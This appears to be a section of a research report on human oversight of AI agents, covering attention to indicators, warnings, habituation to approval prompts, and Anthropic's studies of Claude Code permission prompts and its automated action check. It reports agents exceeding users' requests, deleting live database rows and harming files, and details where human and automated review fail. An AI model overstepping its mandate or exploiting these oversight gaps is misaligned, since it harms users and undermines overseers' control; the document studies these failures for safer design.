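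In a second experiment, 81 people watched the video before the paper test. Of these, 44 got an additional signal, a translucent red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking.

| Signal | Task | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked the signal from a list | Picked "the webcam began recording" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, first experiment | On the computer | 28% | 45% | 34% |
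| Light, first experiment | On paper | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Light, second experiment | On the computer | 16% | 41% | 38% |
| Light, second experiment | On paper | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Light and red symbol | On the computer | 66% | 93% | 25% |
| Light and red symbol | On paper | 41% | 59% | 18% |

Poor memory probably doesn't fully explain the figures for the light. In the first experiment, the researchers judged from the webcam footage that 46 of 94 participants (49%) looked at the camera during the computer task, close to the 45% who picked the light from the list. All 46 looked within four seconds, most of them at once. People seem to have noticed the light as it came on or not at all, although ten seconds is too short to show whether they would eventually notice a light that stays on for minutes.

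The paper task shows how easily people can miss the light. Almost nobody saw it, even though they were still sitting in front of the laptop. Portnoff and colleagues always ran the paper task second, which was a weakness in the design, but they found no clear sign that the order affected the results for the light.

The red symbol was far more noticeable, and even among people looking at paper, more than half noticed it. But during the computer task, only 25% of people with the symbol realized that the webcam was recording, compared with 38% of those without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Some remembered only flashing red arrows or shapes. The symbol therefore greatly increased noticing without a corresponding gain in understanding, the next step in the chain of premises.

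Phones now use a similar signal: since Android 12, an indicator has appeared at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. Android 17 extends this to location, according to Android's *Privacy indicators*. Users can tap the indicator to see which app is responsible, but evidence on whether they notice it is thin. *(In)visible Privacy Indicator* (2024), a study of 44 people, found that roughly six in ten recognized the ordinary camera indicator. Sound may not work better. In *Aware* (2016), a hidden app took a photo while participants browsed the internet on a phone, and only 18% correctly noticed the shutter sound. Neither figure measures how often people notice such signals in daily life, where most accompany a video call or photo that the user wanted.

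### Waiting for an agent

Unlike someone whose webcam comes on unexpectedly, someone using an agent started it and knows it is running. She needs to know whether it is going wrong, and an activity indicator can't show that. Chrome's tab glows the same way whether the agent is cancelling the puzzle app or the newspaper. A live view or a trace could show her the difference, if she is watching.

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked at what people do while they wait for an agent. They interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company who used agents daily, and asked each about their two or three most recent waits. Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned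 their phones or social media. Most did both, watching during some waits and leaving during others. They found it hard to choose because they couldn't predict how long a task would take. One said it might be "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Watching sometimes helped. One participant saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But the interviewees mostly described traces as illegible, and a participant without a technical background said "I don't know what it's doing" and ended up trusting the agent. Another reported regularly missing when a run finished, despite watching for it. So even people who use agents every day and want to catch errors can miss what the display shows.

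Pu and colleagues then built a side panel called Sidecar, which sits next to the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. A second AI model reads the agent's trace and unfinished work. It lists in small text some decisions the agent made without instructions, along with ideas the user might want to explore. The user can ask the panel questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task of about 15 minutes with the panel and one without, in varying order. Eight made short promotional videos with an agent and eight built small web tools. The researchers encouraged them to do whatever they would normally do while waiting. The median waits were similar in the two conditions, at 72 and 76 seconds.

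| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task while waiting" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing while I waited" | 4.5 | 5.0 |
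| Noticing decisions by the AI that the user hadn't requested | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The last five rows are median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. With the panel, participants' attention strayed much less and they felt more involved. Both gains were clear, but the work was also more mentally demanding. The last two rows matter most for oversight, and their differences were small enough to be chance (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). With only 16 people, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement, and six participants said the panel helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. The researchers planted no errors, so they didn't test whether anyone became better at catching them.

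Time spent on other tabs is also an imperfect measure of attention because it doesn't count phone use. One participant used a phone instead of switching tabs so that the agent would remain visible. Many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat. The study lasted a single session, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

The panel probably kept people in the tab because it gave them something to do, which a badge does not. Fourteen of the 16 people typed messages into it, and they opened 45 of the 112 suggestions it offered. The closest comparison of ordinary displays comes from the tasks without the panel. People switched away substantially more while making videos than while building web tools. The screen showed little more than a spinner during video tasks, but people building web tools could watch the trace and the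 growing code. A detailed live view may therefore keep some people watching, at least if they have the skills to follow it. However, the two tasks differed in other ways, and different people did them.

A passive display is therefore useful to the user cancelling her puzzle app mainly while she is already looking at the tab. The glow shows that the agent is still working, and the live view gives her a chance to see "Daily Access" on the cancellation page. If she has gone to answer her email, both may be on a tab she can't see, and she has to remember to go back. A participant in the trial who kept going back complained that "your vigilance is everywhere". Many people who had looked away did notice the red camera symbol, but only because it flashed across the whole screen, which is closer to an interruption than to a badge. The product would have to interrupt her to bring her back before the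 agent confirms the cancellation.

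## When a display does change what people do

Interrupting people can change what they do. Phone users have blocked apps after seeing how often those apps used their data, and browser users heed most warnings about malicious websites. These are the best results for displays. But a change in behavior doesn't always show that people understood what they saw, because some displays work even on people who misread them.

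### Showing people what their apps had done

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, followed 23 people using their own Android phones for 22 days. In the first week, they only recorded which data the apps used. In the second, they gave participants AppOps, a permission manager that Google had hidden in some versions of Android, and announced it by email and text message. AppOps let users block an individual app's access to one kind of data, such as location.

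In the last eight days, participants also got about one "nudge" a day. Each nudge filled the screen and showed how many apps had used one kind of data, and how many times in total. It also named three of the apps. A highlighted button opened AppOps, a second led to a count for each app, and a third read "Keep sharing my location", or the equivalent for other kinds of data.

During those eight days, 22 of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions, 21 of them by going straight from a nudge to AppOps. Sixteen blocked something, and 14 of them did so in direct response to a nudge. (The abstract gives the share who restricted permissions as 58%, but 14 of 23 is 61%.)

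The nudges explain only part of this. In the week before they began, 22 participants had already reviewed their permissions and 15 had blocked something, prompted only by the announcement. Participants blocked 272 permissions that week, compared with 122 in the nudge phase. But people can't block the same permission twice, and interest in AppOps had dropped sharply within days of the announcement. The nudges brought people back, and five participants blocked permissions for the first time. The study had no comparison group without nudges, so we can't know how many would have returned anyway. An easy control and one message about it may have been enough for most participants.

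Most individual nudges failed. Of the 125 that participants received, 17 led to a restriction within ten minutes. Participants ignored 41 and answered 31 with "keep sharing", sometimes just to get rid of the screen. One participant always got her nudges at work. Another was running when a nudge covered his running app, and he dismissed it so fast that he hardly saw it.

When a nudge did work, it was mostly because of the number of accesses it reported. All eight interviewed participants said that the frequency had caught their attention. One who saw a count of 4,182 said it was like "being followed by my own phone", and he deleted a weather app that had checked his location thousands of times. Android's old installation screen could have shown him only that the app was able to read his location, while the nudge showed how often it had done so. The nudge is therefore more like an agent's trace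 than a permission list is, since the nudge and the trace both show behavior.

### Putting the alternatives side by side

On Android in 2012, users who wanted to compare two apps' permissions had to open one app's page, read its list, go back twice and start again with the other. In *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, Egelman, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested an effortless comparison. They showed 483 people in the United States four similar apps side by side and asked which one they would be most willing to buy. They varied the names, icons and descriptions so that only price and permissions differed consistently.

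| Price | What the app could use | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| $0.49 | Internet, location, microphone | 212 |
| $0.99 | Internet, microphone | 77 |
| $1.49 | Internet, location | 74 |
| $1.99 | Internet only | 120 |

A quarter of participants chose the most private app even though it cost four times as much as the cheapest. Of those people, 46% said permissions influenced their choice most, while 62% of those who picked the cheapest app said its cost did.

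Most of this effect disappeared when people saw only one app. In a second experiment, 353 Android users stated how much they would need to be paid to install a $0.99 app for a private test. The auction was designed to encourage honest bids, and the app's permissions were varied at random. People asked for more money if the app requested access to their contacts. Access to their location or photos made no detectable difference, and no permission affected what they thought the app should sell for.

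The same kind of information therefore mattered much more when people could see an alternative. Egelman and colleagues call their results upper bounds, because nobody in the first experiment spent any money and real app stores rarely offer four apps that differ so clearly. Each experiment also took place in a single sitting.

### Asking at the moment of use

When a permission request appears while people are using an app, they may have some idea of why the app is requesting the data. Before Android had these requests, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied what people would want from them. The researchers gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources and occasionally took a screenshot when an app used something sensitive, such as location or text messages. At the end of the week,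 participants looked at some of their own screenshots and guessed what the app had been doing. The researchers then told them what it had been doing and asked whether they would have prevented it.

Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 they saw. In about half of those cases, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. In about a third, they considered the data private. They objected to 29% of requests from apps that were visible or otherwise noticeable at the time, and to 43% from apps running unseen in the background. Without help, though, they were only slightly better than chance at telling what an app was accessing. For the requests they wanted to block, they had picked the right kind of access from five options 24% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

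People's answers depended so much on context that one answer poorly predicted the next. When the survey happened to ask a person twice about the same app and the same permission, the two answers agreed only 51% of the time. When the app was also equally visible both times, agreement rose to 84%. This is a reason to be cautious about any button that lets an agent do everything on a website from then on, because the user presses it with one action in mind and might answer differently for the next.

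All of these were wishes that people expressed afterwards. Actual refusals are less common. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, recorded the decisions of 157 people in the United States over six weeks and often asked for their reasons immediately. Participants denied 16% of requests, and about half of them denied at least one. They could give several reasons for each decision:

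| Reason for denying | Share of denials | Reason for allowing | Share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app shouldn't need this | 41% | I want a feature that requires it | 68% |
| The app will still work without it | 40% | I trust the developer | 32% |
| I can always grant it later | 40% | The app won't work otherwise | 24% |
| I don't use the feature it is for | 35% | I have nothing to hide | 18% |
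| I wanted the screen to go away | 13% | I wanted the screen to go away | 10% |

Most of these reasons concern what the app is for, and only a small minority of decisions were attempts to get the request off the screen. People were apparently thinking about the request, unlike most users of the old installation screen.

The largest study of these prompts found almost the same refusal rate: participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, observed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each. (An earlier version, Cao's thesis (2020), *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations*, reports 1,780 participants.) The refusal rate was 30% for the microphone and 12% for storage. Average rates by country or region ranged from 12% in the United States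 to 33% in Hong Kong. This study and the one by Bonné and colleagues both required people to install an app that could monitor their screens, so the most cautious users probably did not take part.

Participants denied 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected but only 12.2% of those they had. They reported their expectations just after deciding, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their decisions, but the pattern matches what Wijesekera and colleagues found.

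Cao and colleagues also report that people denied 7.1% of requests when the app had shown an explanation first and 15.4% when it hadn't. This difference is less reliable because some apps put the explanation on a separate screen with a "Not now" button. Anyone who pressed it never saw Android's prompt, so the study didn't count a denial. Explanations may therefore just have led people to refuse one screen earlier. The researchers found 540 such refusals among the English messages. Adding them to the 1,804 explained requests that reached a decision would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to roughly 28%.

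None of these studies measured whether people refused the right requests, and there is some evidence that they allowed the wrong ones. In Bonné and colleagues' study, participants who had just allowed a request said 10% of the time that they minded giving the app that access. In the final survey, the researchers explained what apps could do with permissions already granted on participants' phones, for example that an app with access to storage could see their photos. Participants were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of these permissions, so some had probably not understood what they were agreeing to.

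### Heeding a warning without understanding it

Browser warnings are the clearest evidence that a display can change what people do without improving their understanding. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. Some warned of malware or of phishing, in which a fake site tries to steal personal details. Others were SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is private and leads to the right server. All the warnings filled the page but let the user continue.

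| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | Share of warnings people clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | 1 | About a tenth |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | 2 | About a quarter |
| Firefox, SSL | 3 | 33.0% |
| Chrome, SSL | 1 | 70.2% |

These rates are far better than in the bank study, where the missing padlock stopped nobody. The malware and phishing rates are also easy to interpret, because nearly all of those warnings were correct and users were right to turn back.

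SSL warnings are harder to judge, since many come from safe websites that are badly configured. Someone who clicks through may have ignored the warning or worked out that it was a false alarm. Akhawe and Felt found signs of deliberate choice. A fifth of the Firefox users who continued past an SSL warning first switched off the option to remember their decision permanently.

Appearance explained only part of the gap in how often people heeded the two browsers' SSL warnings. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome warned people again each time they returned to the same site. But when Google briefly ran a version of Firefox's warning inside Chrome, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from about 30% to 44%.

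Google then tried to write a better SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two goals. Comprehension means the user can make an informed decision, and adherence, often called compliance, means she heeds the warning by not proceeding. The team, led by Adrienne Porter Felt, who also led the 2012 Android study, wanted comprehension first and would settle for adherence if that failed.

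To count as informed, a user had to know three things about the warning. First, the possible attacker is somewhere between her computer and the website, so she should worry about the café's WiFi rather than whether the site is honest. Second, all her data on that site is at risk, including what is already there. Third, false alarms are less likely on well-run sites. In earlier interviews that the paper cites, six non-experts got the third point backwards. They thought they could ignore the warning on a bank's website because banks have good security.

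The old Chrome warning began with "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and discussed certificates and operating systems at about an eleventh-grade reading level. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Its reading level was between sixth and seventh grade. The team followed the standard advice to be brief, simple and specific, but found that these goals conflicted because a short text without technical terms can't explain much.

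The new SSL warning hardly improved comprehension. In 7,537 responses to short surveys, people understood slightly better where the threat came from, but overall they understood the new text poorly, as they did the warnings of all four browsers tested. They did heed the new warning more often. Adherence rose by nearly 30 percentage points in a field experiment, and after Google released the design in Chrome 37, the share of SSL warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

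Felt, Ainslie and colleagues credit what they call opinionated design, in which designers use the layout to recommend one choice, so users can follow the advice without reading the text. The browser has already stopped the connection, so a user who does nothing is safe. The button that leads back to safety is bright blue, the color Google uses for the main action on its other pages. To continue, the user has to open an "Advanced" section and find a plain gray link. This extra step takes effort and suggests that the browser's makers don't recommend continuing.

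Click counts can't show whether people became better at recognizing real attacks, since the browser usually can't detect which warnings are false. Comprehension was so low that people probably just became more likely to turn back from any site with a warning, harmless or dangerous. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a browser, because a real attack could harm the user far more than the minor inconvenience of giving up on a misconfigured website.

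Opinionated design is less suited to many of an agent's actions, because it works only if the designer knows in advance which choice is safe. If a prompt to confirm a cancellation highlighted "Deny", the user would be more likely to stop the agent from cancelling her newspaper, but also more likely to stop it from cancelling the puzzle app, as she had asked it to do. Agent makers can still use the method where caution is nearly always right, such as before an agent types a password into an unfamiliar site. But which subscription to cancel depends on what the user wants, and the designer doesn't know that.

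### What an agent's display could borrow

The displays that changed behavior were specific, and an agent's display can be specific too. Before the agent cancels a subscription, for example, a prompt could show the subscription's name and price, rather than just a request to click a button on the publisher's site.

Surprising the user is harder. The location counts worked because the figures were far higher than people had assumed, but most steps in a trace are what the user would expect. It wouldn't surprise her that the agent opened six receipts. The one surprising item would be the newspaper, and the agent's maker can't make it stand out unless the software detects that something doesn't fit. If the agent has mistaken "Daily Access" for the puzzle app, it may well describe the subscription to her as the puzzle app. A prompt that copied the name from the publisher's page would be safer.

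Participants in Egelman and colleagues' study noticed permissions when they saw the alternatives side by side. A prompt could similarly show the user's original request next to the subscription the agent has selected and the other subscription on the account. The user could then spot the mismatch without reading the trace, and the software wouldn't have to detect it. None of these studies tested such a prompt. Comparing whole products before installation looks less promising, because today's install warnings barely distinguish one agent from another.

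An agent's maker can easily time a prompt to appear before an irreversible step, but the user may not be ready for it. A phone app requests camera access when someone is trying to take a picture, whereas an agent's prompt appears when the user is doing something else, which makes it more like the nudge that interrupted the runner. Most of an agent's actions also resemble the background requests in Wijesekera and colleagues' study, which people most wanted to block and were worst at identifying. An agent's user therefore needs the prompt more than a phone user does, but has less context for answering it.

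The successful displays also gave people something easy to do. The nudge's main button opened the right settings, and Chrome's led away from the danger. Refusing also had few consequences. In 40% of denials, participants in Bonné and colleagues' study said one reason was that they could always grant the permission later. With an agent, pressing "Deny" may leave the task half done, which is a strong reason to press "Allow". A button for "keep this one and cancel the other" would let the user correct the mistake and still get what she asked for.

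Several of these effects come from short studies. Almuhimedi and colleagues sent nudges for eight days and leave open whether the effect would last. People already responded less to the second nudge about the same kind of data. The two studies of real permission decisions ran longer, but phone prompts are fairly rare. Cao and colleagues' participants each made about 21 decisions in 30 days, while people in the simulated agent session described earlier had to make almost as many in 15 minutes.

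## What happens when approval prompts are repeated

An agent can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Oversight then depends on the user giving the fiftieth request as much attention as the first, and research on repetition suggests that she won't. Psychologists call this loss of attention habituation and treat it as a basic form of learning. On the usual account, the brain keeps a rough model of what it has seen and automatically responds less to new sights that match it. The response partly recovers after a rest, as the model fades.

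Approval prompts look familiar every time, but the line that names the action changes. Ignoring them can therefore cause harm in a way that ignoring an unchanging screen does not.

### Five days in a scanner, three weeks with a phone

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation to security warnings over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At each session they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Activity in the brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also settled on fewer points, with the average falling from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

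Half of the warnings changed their appearance each time they were shown, with an added symbol, a red background, or a jiggling or zooming movement. Attention to these fell more slowly. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, an earlier paper by the same team (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), had reported this effect within a single session, using brain scans of 25 people and the mouse movements of 80 others on their own computers.

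Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment to study decisions, which brain activity and eye movements don't measure. They built an app store, told 102 students that it belonged to someone else, and had them install and rank three apps on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four were forbidden: charging purchases to a credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting, so they knew what to refuse. They saw about five permission screens a day, and more than a third of the screens listed at least one forbidden permission.

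At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden requests. By the end, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among the 55 students whose screens always looked the same and to 76% among the 47 whose screens kept changing. In the study's statistical model, each additional screen reduced the odds of a refusal by just under 3%, and a break of a day or more roughly doubled them, though the estimate for breaks is imprecise.

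Poor understanding probably doesn't explain this decline. In a final survey, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. The students may instead have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that nothing bad happened to the group with changing screens either, and that group kept refusing risky apps far more often. The researchers don't report how often either group refused harmless apps, so the changing screens may have made people warier in general.

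The students each saw about 70 screens over three weeks, with a night's rest after every five. Someone using a coding agent can see that many in a day. The agent's developer could vary how its prompts look, and this experiment suggests that users would then catch more problems. But random variation draws attention to every prompt, including the harmless majority, and the students still refused less often over time when the screens varied. Changing the appearance only for dangerous actions would work better, if the software could identify them.

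Vance and colleagues also summarize a 2013 experiment that used prompts similar to an agent's. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got people used to a dialog box by showing it repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% of people recognized the change immediately.

Evidence from people who review agents' work professionally is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten sets of code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. From the first half of their reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more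 lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents' makers released updates during the period. If the code got better, careful reviewers would approve more of it too. The drop in comments is also weaker evidence of habituation than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

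Habituation comes from seeing a prompt often. People also miss more dangers when the dangers are rare, even if they are searching for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Players of a baggage-screening phone game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

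The effect occurs with emails as well as pictures. The security company Kaspersky describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 33 students dealt with emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malware. The rarer the malicious emails were, the harder the students found them to spot.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, and their criterion for doing so shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell a target from a non-target, did not reliably change. The real shift in criterion may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

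The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. An agent's user gets similar feedback when she approves a command and the work continues without trouble. She repeatedly learns that approving was fine, which is usually true.

If people can still recognize rare targets, they should be able to correct some of their misses easily. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had 20 people look for tools among other objects. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools. Others who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10%. They had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. An agent's user can correct a mistaken approval this way only if the command hasn't run yet or the product can undo it.

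Other misses come from inattention, which a correction key can't fix. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that have also failed, including forcing people to wait before answering, splitting the picture into two parts, and showing searchers which areas they hadn't yet looked at.

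Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues mixed 50 extra pictures containing targets with 250 ordinary ones and told people afterwards where each planted target had been. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. An agent's maker could occasionally add a fake dangerous command to the approval prompts. But people mainly got better at finding targets that resembled the planted ones, and an agent's mistakes vary widely. Practice at refusing mass deletions probably wouldn't help the user notice "Daily Access" on a cancellation page.

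### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

They may well do so, but we can't tell from the approval rate. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, so her approval rate is 99%. The table compares her with other invented reviewers.

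| Invented reviewer | Harmless commands refused | Dangerous commands refused | Approval rate | Dangerous commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only the dangerous ones | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0 |
| Reads everything, also refuses 20 harmless commands she would rather do differently | 20 | 10 | 97% | 0 |
| Reads nothing, refuses 3% at random | 29.7 | 0.3 | 97% | 9.7 |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, refuses nothing else | 0 | 1.4 | 99.9% | 8.6 |
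| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

Two of these reviewers have exactly the rate that Anthropic reports, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops almost none. Nobody knows what share of commands in real use are dangerous. If it is far below 1%, the rate is an even weaker measure of how well reviewers catch them.

Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed nearly any command. The 97% therefore leaves out many commands that users would have approved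 without looking, because they are no longer asked about them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. The paper describes users who accept the risk of unapproved actions because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

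Approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task. Software that learns a user's preferences from her clicks could therefore treat approvals she gave because she was tired as evidence of what she wants.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more than individual commands. That is plausible, but people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety. They may dislike the approach, or only realize what they wanted once they see the agent's version. People rarely have such reasons to reject a single command.

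The prompts also differ in what they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives users the least information, while plans are among the most informative. The gap between 3% and 39% could come from repetition, content or preference, and the usage data aren't enough to separate these causes. The plan review studies later in this report test whether people catch errors in plans.

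### One dangerous command per tester

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command to see whether the tester would refuse it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

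Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The check blocked 937 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands were stopped by only one of the two, and the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

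| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Adding a human as a backup to the check, as is often proposed, would have caught 6 more commands and raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

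Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Overall, they refused 13.6%.

This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic's article doesn't report whether the timing was random or how many testers were in each group. The testers could also have come to expect safe commands (the rare-target effect), which the study can't distinguish from habituation.

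Anthropic has an interest in the result because the check is part of its product, and the article announced that the check would become the default on several plans. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers in much detail. It calls them professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who can't read a shell command has no good reason to refuse it.

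The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a deleted folder would not have hurt them. In the bank study described earlier, people behaved more securely with their own accounts than when playing a role. Motivation also affects searches for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports fewer misses among people with more intrinsic motivation, and in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they refused three times as many, about six in ten would still run. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

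Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for the study, meaning how often testers refused ordinary prompts or how often the check would have blocked them. If testers refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. They would then have responded to danger a little, but been strongly inclined to approve any prompt.

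### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

People do much better when they expect threats. The software developer Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them.

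The gap between 66% and 13.6% is too large to attribute to any one difference between the studies. The players had chosen to play a security game, knew they were looking for threats, and had a score to protect. Threats were also common in the game. The testers thought they were in a coding study and encountered a single threat among dozens of harmless prompts.

Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so the fairest comparison is with the most blatant threats in the game. Players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. If the testers had similar knowledge, most of them could have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it, and they failed because they weren't paying attention or didn't expect a threat. This fits the finding that rarity affects people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to recognize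 one.

Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time, and another that points the project to an internal package source 59% of the time. Blocking safe commands this often would make it hard for an agent to finish its work. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

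Even in the game, some people didn't read, and 7% of players approved every command. The most frequently missed threat looked routine, and 65% approved it even though a log just above the prompt showed what it would really do. Players missed threats less often over the first few commands, then more often again towards the end of a game. Wauters sees signs of fatigue in the later rise, but also suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out.

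### How well the automated check does elsewhere

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check outside the experiment, using real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

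These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 manual sessions were flagged, compared with 300 in every 100,000 sessions with the check. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 with the check, reversing the ranking. These flag rates are invented, as Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison is compatible with the check being safer, but it's much weaker evidence than the experiment.

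The check did somewhat worse on dangerous actions from real work than it had in the experiment. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 cases in which the agent went beyond what an employee had asked for, and the check missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company called the check "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

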